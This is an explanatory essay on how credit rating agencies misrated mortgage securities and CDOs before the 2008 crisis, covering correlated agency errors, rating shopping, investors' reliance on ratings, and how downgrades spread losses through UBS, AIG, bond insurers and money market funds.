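The agency added most to the AAA share of the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share averaged 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, for a total of 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest share under the model, the AAA share was 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs of very different quality had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

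Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by factors that could justify departing from the model, such as the experience of a CDO's manager or extra protections like insurance. The CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The agency also departed from its published standard for how rarely an AAA tranche should default. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the CDOs met that standard, and most met only the standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

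### Honest error or paid leniency?

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of Senator Levin's subcommittee, quotes a Moody's managing director who wrote after the first losses that the errors made the firm look "incompetent at credit analysis, or like we sold our soul to the devil", or a bit of both. The subcommittee concluded that analysts at Moody's and S&P had known about careless lending, rising fraud and unsustainable house prices, and that accurate ratings would have hurt both firms' short-term profits.

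The agencies replied that almost nobody had expected such a fall in house prices. Moody's said it had raised its loss expectations on subprime loans by about 30% between 2003 and 2006 and had warned investors about declining lending standards. Stein's account fits this defence, since his team deliberately made the model stricter than the data implied. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS also seem to have believed the ratings, because they kept many of the top-rated tranches of the CDOs they created.

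In emails that the SEC published, one analyst wrote that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But Griffin and Tang point out that the SEC had examined more than two million emails, and only a few were embarrassing. The emails show that some analysts had doubts, but not how often an agency raised a rating to please a client.

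Griffin and Tang ran a better test in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, comparing two teams that used the same model at a single agency. The ratings team dealt with the banks and graded new CDOs. The surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterwards and did not bring in business. The comparison covered 355 CDOs for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the original rating.

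On average, the surveillance team assumed a default correlation 14.9% higher than the ratings team did, and judged the collateral's quality to be a third of a notch lower. Its view of correlation also proved more accurate, because the CDOs on which it was more pessimistic than the ratings team later suffered worse downgrades. The gap was close to zero in the early years and widened from 2005 to 2007. Changes in the collateral between the two reports did not explain it.

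Pressure to win business is a better explanation for this gap than shared ignorance, since both teams worked for the same firm with the same model. Griffin and Tang also found that, by the surveillance team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for that grade. The agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the surveillance report.

Pressure to please clients can explain only part of the error, because about four fifths of the CDOs still passed the AAA test on the surveillance team's assumptions. The true number of failures was probably somewhat higher, because Griffin and Tang had to take one input from the original rating reports. Even so, the surveillance team, which had no clients to please, would have approved most of the AAA grades, so it must have shared much of the ratings team's error about housing.

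Ashcraft and colleagues call their evidence on incentives in rating mortgage securities inconclusive. The loosening of standards after 2004 fits theories in which agencies relax their standards when fees are high compared with the cost of a damaged reputation, but it also fits agencies being slow to notice how quickly loans were getting worse.

Honest error and leniency could each make all three agencies wrong together. The agencies worked with similar models and data, so they made similar honest errors. They were also lenient at the same time because the same investment banks paid all three, and each agency knew that a strict rating might send the next deal to a competitor.

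### Why three agencies were not three independent checks

According to Coval and colleagues, the standard CDO software of Moody's, S&P and Fitch used versions of the same statistical method, called a copula. The software draws a random number for each debt and counts it as defaulted if the number falls below a cut-off. For a debt with a 5% chance of default, the modeller sets the cut-off so that 5% of draws fall below it. The draws for different debts are linked, as if a common economic shock partly determined each one. The stronger the link, the more often the debts default together. In the most popular version, a single correlation figure for each pair of debts sets the strength of their link.

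A copula model can simulate many defaults at once if the user enters a high enough correlation. The agencies' shared method was therefore less dangerous than their shared belief that the right correlation was low. They had little evidence to correct that belief, because all three relied on the same decades of rising house prices.

Their models for mortgage securities were similar too. Moody's and S&P used nearly the same facts about each loan, including the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, and the documentation. Errors in those facts, such as exaggerated incomes, would mislead both agencies.

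CDO ratings repeated the errors in mortgage ratings. An analyst rating a CDO generally started from the ratings of the mortgage securities in the pool rather than reviewing the thousands of underlying home loans. An agency used its own earlier ratings unchanged and usually lowered those from a competitor. If it had rated a mortgage security too high, it carried the error into the CDO rating, and the second layer of tranches magnified it.

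Issuers could make the problem worse because they had free access to the agencies' CDO software and could test a deal before asking for a rating. This let bankers look for assets whose risk the models underestimated. If two agencies' models had the same weakness, the same deal could exploit both. In 2010, the New York Attorney General was reportedly investigating whether eight large issuers had worked out how the rating models for mortgage securities behaved and exploited them in a similar way.

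Most buyers saw ratings from the same two firms. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's data on the securities that CDOs held, S&P and Moody's had each rated about 96% of the rated tranches issued in 2007, and Fitch about 30%. How much information the additional ratings provided depends on how correlated the agencies' errors were.

Suppose that N judges estimate the same thing. Their errors average zero and all have the same variance, σ², and the error correlation between any two judges is ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

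(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If M fully independent judges average their estimates, the variance is σ² / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of judges:

**N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between the rating agencies' errors, so the value of 0.8 used here is only an illustration. At that value, the effective number of independent agencies among three is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15. An investor who averages all three ratings does hardly better than one who reads a single rating.

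| Error correlation (ρ) | Two judges | Three judges | Twenty judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 4.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of judges grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is 0.8, the effective number cannot exceed 1.25, however many agencies enter the market. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 have a higher effective number than twenty with a correlation of 0.8.

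The formula also applies to pools of debts, with default correlation in place of error correlation. If 100 similar loans have a default correlation of 0.2, the pool's default rate is only as predictable as that of about five independent loans. The agencies overestimated how diversified mortgage pools were, and investors could easily make the same mistake about the agencies' opinions.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the three agencies' grades. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81% of the tranches they both rated, and S&P and Moody's did so for about 70%. The grades could have matched this closely even with independent errors, if those errors had been tiny compared with the real differences between securities, so these figures do not by themselves measure how correlated the errors were.

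But the later downgrades suggest that the errors were large. Suppose, for illustration, that the agencies' errors were unrelated to the securities' true quality and had half its variance. For the agencies' grades to correlate at 0.97, their errors would have to correlate at about 0.91. When judges are often badly wrong, close agreement between them means that they are making the same mistakes.

### Rating shopping and the value of a second opinion

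Published ratings may also have agreed because issuers could ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous, a practice called rating shopping. Investors never saw the opinions that issuers turned down.

S&P assumed that different industries were uncorrelated, which made it an attractive choice for some CDOs. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list for possible rating changes. S&P alone had rated 14 of the 18. Mark Adelson, then an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, thought the missing second ratings probably reflected ratings shopping.

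Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for the same pattern in about 28,000 rated tranches. Among tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, while those with two did about as well as those with three. Without these controls, the share downgraded by January 2008 rose with the number of ratings, from 12.8% of tranches with one rating to 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. Tranches with more ratings may have been more complex or come from worse years.

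Among tranches first rated AAA, those with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. The difference between one rating and two was smaller and not statistically significant. Additional ratings therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, most likely because issuers with doubtful deals had found only one agency willing to give the grade they wanted.

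Shopping of this kind cannot explain most of the collapse, because only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating. About 86% had two or three, and agencies downgraded many of those too. But a second published rating does not rule out pressure on the agencies. An issuer negotiating with two of them can threaten to drop whichever is stricter, and both may then relax their standards to stay on the deal.

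Shopping also makes independent judges less useful to investors, because the issuer can choose the highest rating. Suppose that three agencies each make an honest estimate of a security's grade, with independent errors whose standard deviation is one step on the rating scale. An investor who averages all three reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.58 steps. But if the issuer publishes only the highest estimate, the published grade will be too high by about 0.85 steps on average. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, this bias falls to about 0.38 steps, because the agencies' estimates differ less. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, whom Benmelech and Dlugosz cite, developed a model in which shopping biases ratings in this way.

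Independent agencies can protect investors only if investors see every rating. The 2001 US capital rule required banks to use the lowest rating on a security, but most traded securities needed only one, so an issuer could satisfy the rule without disclosing lower ratings from other agencies.

Adding another agency could even make the existing ones less reliable. The economists Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative to investors as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P.

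## What reliance on ratings did to independent analysis

Because the agencies tended to be wrong together, a second rating gave investors little protection. Banks, funds and insurers could have gained more protection by each analyzing securities themselves before buying, since their mistakes might have differed from the agencies'. Few buyers of AAA securities seem to have done this, and for most of them relying on the ratings was a reasonable choice.

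### Why checking a rating rarely paid

To check a mortgage security properly, an investor had to model thousands of home loans and the rules that divided their payments among tranches. Suppose this costs $50,000 and a fund wants to buy $5 million of an AAA tranche paying 0.2 percentage points more than a government bond. The extra income is $10,000 a year, so the check would use up five years of it. If fifty buyers each did the same work, they would spend $2.5 million to repeat what the agency had already done.

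CDOs were even harder to analyze, because a CDO holding 100 mortgage securities, each backed by 3,000 loans, depends on 300,000 borrowers. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, by Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), identifies seven informational frictions in the process that turned subprime loans into securities.

Investors could apparently get some data on the loans, although accounts of the crisis often say they could not. Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, points out that investors and agencies could draw on the same public information when a security was issued, and that datasets such as LoanPerformance covered the individual loans in each pool. The main obstacle was probably the cost of using the data.

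The cost of independent analysis was hardest to justify for the safest tranches. Suppose a good pool and a bad pool look alike. On average, the junior tranche will lose 5% if the pool is good and 20% if it is bad, while the AAA tranche will lose 0.01% if the pool is good and 0.1% if it is bad. An investor with $10 million to spend can save $1.5 million by telling the pools apart before buying a junior tranche, but only $9,000 before buying an AAA tranche. Adelino uses a similar model to show that investors can rationally study junior tranches and ignore the quality of senior ones.

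### Why a shared signal gets too much weight

Even investors who do their own research may give a rating more weight than its accuracy deserves. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) show how this can happen even when everyone is rational.

In their model, many people each make a decision, such as how much to pay for a bond. Everyone wants to be close to the truth, but also close to what the others decide. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching the others. Each person's best decision is

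(1 − *r*) × (estimate of the truth) + *r* × (estimate of the average decision).

In Morris and Shin's model, everyone sees the same public signal, such as a rating, and each person also has a private signal, such as the result of their own research. Both signals contain errors. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. They write α for the public signal's precision and β for the private signal's.

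Someone who cares only about the truth should weight the two signals by their precision, which gives the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). But someone who also wants to match the others has a further reason to use the public signal, because the others have seen it too.

Suppose that everyone else puts a weight *k* on their private signals. An investor then expects the average decision to be *k* times the investor's own estimate of the truth, plus (1 − *k*) times the public signal. Putting this into the rule above, and requiring the investor to choose the same *k* as everyone else, gives the weight on the public signal:

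**α / (α + β(1 − *r*))**

The table below applies this formula to two signals of equal precision. It also shows the resulting error correlation between any two investors, and the maximum number of fully independent judges that a group of such investors could be equivalent to, however large the group.

| Wish to match others (*r*) | Weight on the public signal | Error correlation | Limit on the effective number of judges |
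| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

At *r* = 0.8, a thousand investors who have each done their own research are worth little more than one independent judge. Averaging their decisions cancels out their private errors but not the error in the rating they share. If the rating is one step too high, the average decision is 0.83 steps too high, compared with half a step if no investor cared about matching the others.

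Bond investors had several reasons to care what others thought. A trader who plans to sell next month needs to know what the next buyer will pay. A bank that uses a security as collateral needs lenders to accept it. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) find in a broader class of models that such motives make people's actions more sensitive to public information and the economy more volatile.

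This doesn't mean that investors would be better off without ratings. In Morris and Shin's model, making the public signal more accurate can harm people overall, but only if *r* is above 0.5 and the private signal is at least eight times as precise as the public one. Few buyers of mortgage securities can have known that much more than the agencies. The economist Lars Svensson called the model "actually pro transparency" in the subtitle of his reply, *Social Value of Public Information* (2005).

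The model takes the private signals as given, but in practice investors have to pay for research. Morris and Shin note that if people give private information less weight, it is worth less to them, so they have less reason to acquire it.

A precise rating can greatly reduce the value of an investor's own research. For an investor who cares only about accuracy, the variance of the error is 1/α without research and 1/(α + β) with it, where α is the precision of the rating and β is the precision of the research. If α and β are both 1, research reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5. If α is 4 and β is still 1, research reduces it only from 0.25 to 0.2, a tenth of the benefit. Skipping the research is sensible if the rating really is that precise, but investors who believe α is 4 when it is really 1 give up research worth ten times what they think.

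The wish to match others further lowers the value of research. If everyone else relies only on the rating, research is worth (1 − *r*)² as much to an investor as it would be if only accuracy mattered. At *r* = 0.8, that is 4%.

### What prices reveal about investors' own analysis

If investors relied entirely on ratings, two similar securities with the same rating should pay about the same yield, and any difference in yield should not predict which one will do worse. Adelino tested this on 67,412 mortgage securities issued in the United States between 2003 and 2007. He measured each security's yield spread, the extra interest it paid over a government bond of similar maturity. He then compared securities with the same rating, type and quarter of issue to see whether those with higher spreads later did worse.

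Securities at the 75th percentile of spreads were 12% to 18% more likely to be downgraded than those at the 25th percentile, and 23% to 33% more likely to default. These are relative increases, so a 30% chance of a downgrade would become roughly 34% or 35%. Adelino could not observe missed payments directly, so he counted a security as defaulted once its rating had fallen to CC or lower.

Some investors judged risk better than the agencies. Adelino compared securities on which yields and ratings disagreed, such as A-rated securities with high yields and BBB-rated ones with low yields. The agencies later downgraded the A-rated group more often, despite its higher rating. The difference was 11 percentage points, or 4 points after adjusting for other differences between the securities.

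But higher yield spreads did not reliably predict downgrades of AAA securities, even though the agencies had downgraded 16% of them by September 2008. Higher spreads did reliably predict downgrades in every lower class. Adelino also checked that the result did not come from how he had measured yields.

AAA securities made up about 90% of the value in the data, so investors' own analysis affected prices mainly in the remaining tenth, where buyers expected to be the first to take losses.

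AAA securities and lower-rated ones had partly different buyers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, bought up to $424 billion of subprime securities between 2004 and 2006, by one account that Adelino cites, and 99% of Fannie Mae's purchases were AAA. Many banks also sponsored funds that borrowed short-term to buy longer-term securities, and the funds sponsored by US banks held about 94% of their assets in AAA securities. Specialized mortgage funds and CDOs bought more of the lower grades.

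The one exception was the largest quarter of deals, where AAA yields did predict downgrades. Investors can buy more of a large deal, which spreads the cost of research over a larger purchase. The finding suggests that AAA buyers could analyse securities when the purchase was large enough to justify that cost.

AAA buyers also seem to have considered the size of the issuer, which was easy to find out. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, by He, Qian and Strahan (2011), compares securities from large issuers with similar securities from small ones. In 2004 to 2006, spreads on large issuers' securities were about 10% (0.15 percentage points) higher, for AAA and lower grades alike. Investors apparently suspected that the agencies favoured their best clients. Large issuers' securities from those years later lost more of their value than small issuers' did.

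He and colleagues also found that investors demanded higher spreads on securities below AAA if fewer agencies had rated them. The spread on a security with one rating was about 9% higher than on one with three, probably because buyers suspected rating shopping. Investors could check the issuer's name and count the ratings without examining the loans.

*The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles* (Deku, Kara and Semeyutin, 2020) examined 4,203 mortgage securities from twelve European countries. Yields predicted downgrades, as in Adelino's study, but in Europe they did so most strongly for AAA securities, and more strongly for securities issued during credit and housing bubbles. Deku and colleagues suggest that investors may have been more cautious in Europe, where the market was newer. The two studies are not fully comparable, because the European one tracked downgrades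 until the end of 2014, while Adelino's data stop in 2008. Still, the European result makes it hard to argue that AAA buyers everywhere ignored the risks of what they were buying.

Investors can use other information and still give ratings too much weight. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, found that prices followed ratings closely even after they controlled for many features of the securities and the loans. But the part of the ratings that these features did not explain was much worse at predicting defaults than at predicting prices. Their preliminary evidence suggests that prices were more sensitive to ratings than the information in the ratings justified.

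We would expect this pattern from Morris and Shin's model, but the lower capital requirement for AAA securities could also produce it. We can't tell from prices alone how much investors valued a rating because they trusted it and how much because of the rules attached to it.

### Warnings before the mass downgrades

Investors who did no research on individual securities could also find public warnings. In October 2006, Moody's Economy.com, a forecasting firm with the same parent company as the rating agency, predicted that the median price of existing homes would fall by 3.6% in 2007. That would be the first full-year fall since the Great Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Housing Prices to Drop, Report Says*. The firm expected declines in 133 of 379 metropolitan areas. Those 133 areas held nearly half the value of the country's single-family homes, the Sun Journal reported.

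Five months later, Fitch told First Pacific Advisors that a lasting fall of 1% to 2% in home prices would break its rating model. An investor who compared this statement with the earlier forecast would have had good reason to doubt Fitch's AAA ratings on subprime securities. But this is easier to see in hindsight. Other forecasters disagreed in 2006, and even this gloomy forecast was far milder than the decline that followed.

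Market prices were a second warning. The ABX indices tracked the cost of insuring subprime mortgage securities through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond defaults. Each index covered 20 securities of the same grade and fell as insurance became more expensive. At a price of 67, someone insuring $100 of securities paid about $33 up front, plus a yearly premium.

The BBB index for the newest deals fell more than 30 points between mid-January and 27 February 2007, when it reached 67.12, as the trade publication Risk reported in *ABX widening stokes credit fears*. Most of the agencies' downgrades of subprime securities that year came five to eight months later, in July, August and October, according to *Analysis of Subprime RMBS Ratings in the USA*, a study by France's financial markets regulator, the AMF.

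But the index was not fully independent of the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that a related index had already dropped in November 2006, just after Moody's and S&P warned they might downgrade parts of one deal. It fell again in December, when two mortgage lenders closed. Traders were reacting partly to the agencies' doubts, but they applied those doubts to the whole market much faster than the agencies did.

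The financial journalist Felix Salmon (2007) listed the prices below that July in *New ABX Mortgage Index Still Looks Ugly*. Of the three series, 06-1 covers the oldest deals and 07-1 the newest.

| Grade | 06-1 | 06-2 | 07-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 99.29 | 97.79 | 96.44 |
| AA | 97.85 | 93.43 | 90.94 |
| A | 90.21 | 77.43 | 70.42 |
| BBB | 80.67 | 56.28 | 48.03 |
| BBB- | 71.75 | 50.00 | 44.86 |

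Traders judged some BBB securities safer than others, pricing the oldest at 81 and the newest at 48. But they still priced AAA securities close to 100. Someone who owned AAA mortgage securities and watched only the AAA index would have seen little cause for alarm.

Bankers had built many AAA tranches of CDOs from BBB mortgage securities. A CDO that held only BBB securities like those in the 07-1 series could have raised about $48 by selling each $100 of securities in its pool. If its AAA tranches made up $70 of each $100, the low end of the usual range, a sale would not have raised enough to repay even the AAA investors. Fear may have pushed the index too low, and a CDO did not have to sell its assets immediately. Even so, an investor could have spotted the danger from the published price of the collateral, without examining any loans.

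### How UBS left its own analysis unused

UBS could afford any analysis it wanted, yet it wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. The bank explained the causes to its shareholders in April 2008, and its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, confirmed that account in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

About half of the loss came from "super senior" tranches, which ranked above even the other AAA tranches of a CDO. Outside investors did not want them because they paid so little interest, and UBS therefore kept the ones it created. Salmon points out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that UBS also bought more than $20 billion of them from other firms. By the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion. It was still adding to these holdings in the second quarter of 2007, after the BBB index had fallen by a third.

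The AAA grade affected every later stage of UBS's risk control. The bank measured risk mainly by value at risk, an estimate of how much a position could lose in all but the worst cases. Its risk staff gave so much weight to the AAA grade that the super senior tranches added nothing to this measure. The tranches therefore disappeared from important internal reports, and senior managers made decisions without seeing how much of them the bank owned. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission adds that the bank's data systems gave risk control too little information about the underlying loans, including the years lenders made them.

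A research group in UBS's investment bank published regular reports with plenty of evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" Meanwhile, the teams that traded mortgage securities and CDOs were asking for permission to take more risk, according to Risk's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

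The bank's internal auditors also told a senior risk committee that losses could suddenly wipe out a CDO's junior tranches and leave the AAA tranches exposed. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun.

The researchers warned of trouble in subprime mortgages, but not of losses on AAA securities, which they did not expect. Like the agencies and the traders in the ABX, they seem to have trusted the junior tranches to absorb any losses.

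UBS's treasury is an example of the wish to match others. It kept a reserve of securities that it could sell or borrow against quickly. In late 2002 or early 2003, the bank's own credit staff lowered their internal grade for Japan, so the treasury had to sell many of its Japanese government bonds. Varma, in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, quotes the bank's requirements for the replacements, which included a rating of AA or AAA and acceptance by lenders as collateral. The treasury bought American asset-backed securities, so UBS's own judgment on Japan led it to buy securities that it chose partly for their ratings.

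The securities were useful as a reserve only if other firms would still buy them in an emergency. UBS assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. When the crisis came, it could not, and it wrote off $1.99 billion on the reserve.

Ratings were only one cause of the bank's losses. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission also blames ambitious growth targets, cheap internal funding and the lack of firm limits on the size of the balance sheet. A bank under less pressure to grow might have listened to its researchers, and a firm cap on holdings would have reduced the losses even if everyone had trusted the AAA grade.

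### When in-house models repeat the mistake

UBS ran some numbers of its own before accepting AAA ratings. It studied past price movements and concluded that, for many of its super senior tranches, insurance against the first 2% to 4% of losses would be enough. If a $1 billion holding with 3% protection lost 20% of its value, the insurance would cover the first $30 million and the bank would bear the remaining $170 million. UBS treated such holdings as fully hedged, so they did not appear in the totals its senior managers saw.

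UBS's stress tests, which estimated its losses in a crisis, also relied on historical statistics. Its staff had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic. The agencies had made much the same mistake with house prices. UBS had its own model, but that model's errors were correlated with the agencies'. A second opinion of this kind adds little independent judgment, even if it comes from a different organization.

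The American insurer AIG is an even clearer example of a firm that failed despite doing its own analysis. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products insured super senior tranches for banks and judged the risk with its own statistical model, developed with the economist Gary Gorton. The model estimated losses from defaults, but not the collateral calls that later forced AIG to seek a government rescue.

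### Skill never acquired, left unused or lost

Investors can lack independent judgment for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some never learn to analyse a security. Others can analyse it, or employ people who can, but do not act on the findings. Still others lost the skill because they stopped practising. Cheaper research may help the first group, while a bank like UBS needs managers who have to respond to their analysts, and people who are losing the skill need to keep using it.

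For many American buyers of AAA securities, the most likely explanation is that they never acquired the skill to do independent analysis, or never paid for the research. The yields on these securities contained no useful information about later downgrades except in the largest deals, where research was most worthwhile. This evidence is indirect, because yields reflect what buyers knew collectively, not what each could do. Some buyers may have had good analysts but assigned them to riskier securities.

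UBS is the best-documented case of expertise that went unused. Its researchers followed the right market and published their findings, and its auditors identified a central weakness of AAA CDO tranches. One bank is not enough to show how common this was, although the Swiss Federal Banking Commission says that nearly all other market participants misjudged the same risks.

There is much less evidence that investors lost skills they once had. If growing reliance on ratings had weakened their judgment during the boom, yields should have predicted downgrades less well each year. Adelino found no such decline between securities issued early and those issued late in the period he studied. In Europe, yields predicted downgrades better during bubbles than at other times.

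Neither study followed individual analysts or credit departments, and Adelino's covers only securities issued over a five-year period. American banks had been choosing bonds under rating-based rules since the 1930s. If their ability to judge bonds had declined over the following decades, data that begin in 2003 would not show it.

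## How downgrades spread losses, and how much of the crisis they explain

Most owners of AAA mortgage securities had never examined the loans behind them, and many first learned of the danger from the agencies. On July 10, 2007, S&P put 612 subprime tranches with an original value of $7.35 billion on watch for a downgrade, and Moody's downgraded 399. According to Bloomberg's *Crisis Flashback* (2017), the hedge fund manager Steve Eisman asked S&P's analysts "Why now?" on a conference call that morning. Late payments had been rising for months by then, and the BBB subprime index had dropped sharply by the end of February.

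The first downgrades covered very little of the market. Moody's announcement affected 6.8% of the securities it had rated from 2006 subprime first mortgages but only 1.2% of their value, so most were probably small junior tranches (reprinted in Calculated Risk's *More Ratings News*, 2007). *Rating Agency Miscellany* (Tanta, 2007) reports that S&P soon downgraded 498 of its 612 tranches and affirmed 74. Even so, the announcements unsettled investors far beyond the mortgage market. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the Dow Jones index fell 148 points, about 1%, and that the dollar hit a new low against the euro.

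In one of the larger rounds that followed, Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of 2006 subprime securities but affirmed its Aaa ratings on $258.6 billion (National Mortgage News, *Moody's Downgrades $33.4B '06 Subprime MBS*). On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's data, the average downgrade of a structured security also grew from 2.5 steps in 2006 to 5.6 steps in 2008, enough to take a BBB security to about B. Buyers stopped trusting new securities as well, and worldwide CDO sales fell from $503 billion in 2007 to $53 billion in 2008.

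### From a lower grade to a forced sale

Downgrades hurt the owners of mortgage securities, even though a downgrade does not change what the borrowers in a pool will repay, because rules and contracts attached costs to a lower grade and because lenders became more cautious.

Suppose a bank owns a $100 million AAA security and pays for it with a repurchase agreement, or repo, a short-term loan secured by the security. The lender protects itself by lending less than the security is worth. With a 5% discount, called a haircut, the bank can borrow $95 million. The agencies then downgrade the security to BB, and its price falls to $80 million.

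The bank has lost $20 million of its owners' money. Under the 2001 US capital rule, the capital it needs to keep the security also rises from $1.6 million to $12.8 million. If the lender raises the haircut to 20%, the bank can borrow only $64 million and must find $31 million in cash, perhaps by the next morning.

Selling the security ends the capital requirement and the need for the loan. But the sale pushes the price down further, so other owners have to record larger losses and their lenders ask for more cash. Some of these owners then sell too. If the losses weaken a bank or an insurer enough, the agencies downgrade the firm itself, which activates the rating triggers in its contracts.

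Some investors had to sell even if they had no debts, because their rules allowed them to hold only investment-grade securities. The Senate subcommittee found that the mass downgrades caused such sales. But in practice, losses did not always spread as directly as in the example. Accounting rules let banks value securities differently from their market prices in some circumstances, and not every fall in market value reduced the capital that regulators counted.

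### Why one investor's mistake would have been a private loss

If only one fund had misjudged these securities, it could have sold them to investors who had judged them correctly and had the cash to buy them. The fund would have lost money, but its loss would have affected almost nobody else.

Investors lose much more when many of them make the same mistake at once. Suppose that each forced sale of $100 million lowers the price by 1%. If one fund sells, it loses $1 million. If thirty funds sell together, the price falls by 30% and each fund loses $30 million, for a total of $900 million, which is 900 times the loss from a single sale. Real prices do not fall in exact proportion to sales, but the example shows why simultaneous errors lead to larger losses than the same errors made at different times. During the crisis, the investors who would normally have bought were also short of cash or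 capital because they owned similar securities.

Borrowing increases the amount that firms sell after a loss. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of its owners' money (equity) has an asset-to-equity ratio of 20. If its assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $4 of equity. To return to a ratio of 20, it can hold only $80 of assets, so a loss of $1 leads to sales of $19.

### AIG

By the end of 2007, AIG had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. CDOs with mixed collateral, including many subprime securities, accounted for only $78 billion of this but nearly all the losses. McDonald and Paulson (2015) point out in *AIG in Hindsight* that a fall in the value of these CDOs could cost AIG money long before any of them missed a payment. AIG had to hand collateral to its trading partners once the fall passed a threshold, and many of these thresholds depended on ratings.

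AIG's contracts with the French bank Société Générale covered $18.6 billion of CDOs. The threshold was 8% as long as both AIG's subsidiary and the insured CDO had AA ratings, and a downgrade of either one lowered it. On a $1 billion CDO that had lost 20% of its value, AIG would owe $120 million with the 8% threshold and $200 million without it. A downgrade could cost AIG $80 million even if the CDO's price had not changed.

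All three agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008. McDonald and Paulson report the amounts below, in billions of dollars.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral paid | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Demands rose by $8.6 billion between September 12 and 15. The triggers probably caused most of this increase, though falling prices may explain part of it, since the investment bank Lehman Brothers also failed on September 15. The triggers account for at most about a quarter of the total demands. Trading partners had demanded the other $23.4 billion earlier, mainly because the insured CDOs had lost value.

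AIG was also facing a second run, which did not depend on a ratings trigger. Its life insurance companies lent out bonds in exchange for cash, usually for a month at a time, and AIG invested 65% of the cash in securities that depended on house prices and loan repayments. These bond loans peaked at $88.4 billion in 2007. After the agencies downgraded AIG in May and June 2008 and it reported large losses in August, the borrowers began to return the bonds and ask for their cash back. They withdrew $5.2 billion on September 15 alone. The bond lending business lost about $21 billion in 2008, and eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital without the government's rescue.

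So AIG would have been in serious trouble even if no contract had mentioned its rating. The rating triggers took away the time it might have used to sell businesses or find a lender.

McDonald and Paulson also estimate how an AIG default might have spread. Six banks were owed most of the missing collateral, and none of them would have lost more than 10% of its equity. But if all six had restored their earlier debt-to-equity ratios by selling assets, they would have had to sell $312 billion worth.

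### Bond insurers and money market funds

Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac guaranteed other borrowers' debts, and a guaranteed bond could carry the insurer's rating. The insurers had long guaranteed the bonds of American towns and states, and before the crisis they also guaranteed CDOs. Ambac wrote off $11.1 billion on CDOs and MBIA $3.5 billion, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. When the agencies downgraded an insurer, they could also downgrade bonds it had guaranteed for towns with no connection to subprime lending.

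MBIA had sold investment contracts that let customers withdraw their money, or demand collateral, if MBIA's rating fell far enough. After Moody's took away MBIA's Aaa rating in June 2008, the company faced up to $2.9 billion in termination payments and $4.5 billion in collateral. It survived without a government rescue, which suggests that a rating trigger is much less dangerous to a firm that has enough cash or easily sold securities to meet the demand.

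Money market funds spread losses differently, through runs. Savers expected to get back a dollar for each dollar they put in, so even a small loss could start a run. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of its assets. The day after Lehman failed, the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that investors then withdrew money from funds that owned no Lehman debt. The funds' managers bought less commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to cover their running costs, and moved their repo lending to safer collateral. This put more pressure on investment banks and finance companies.

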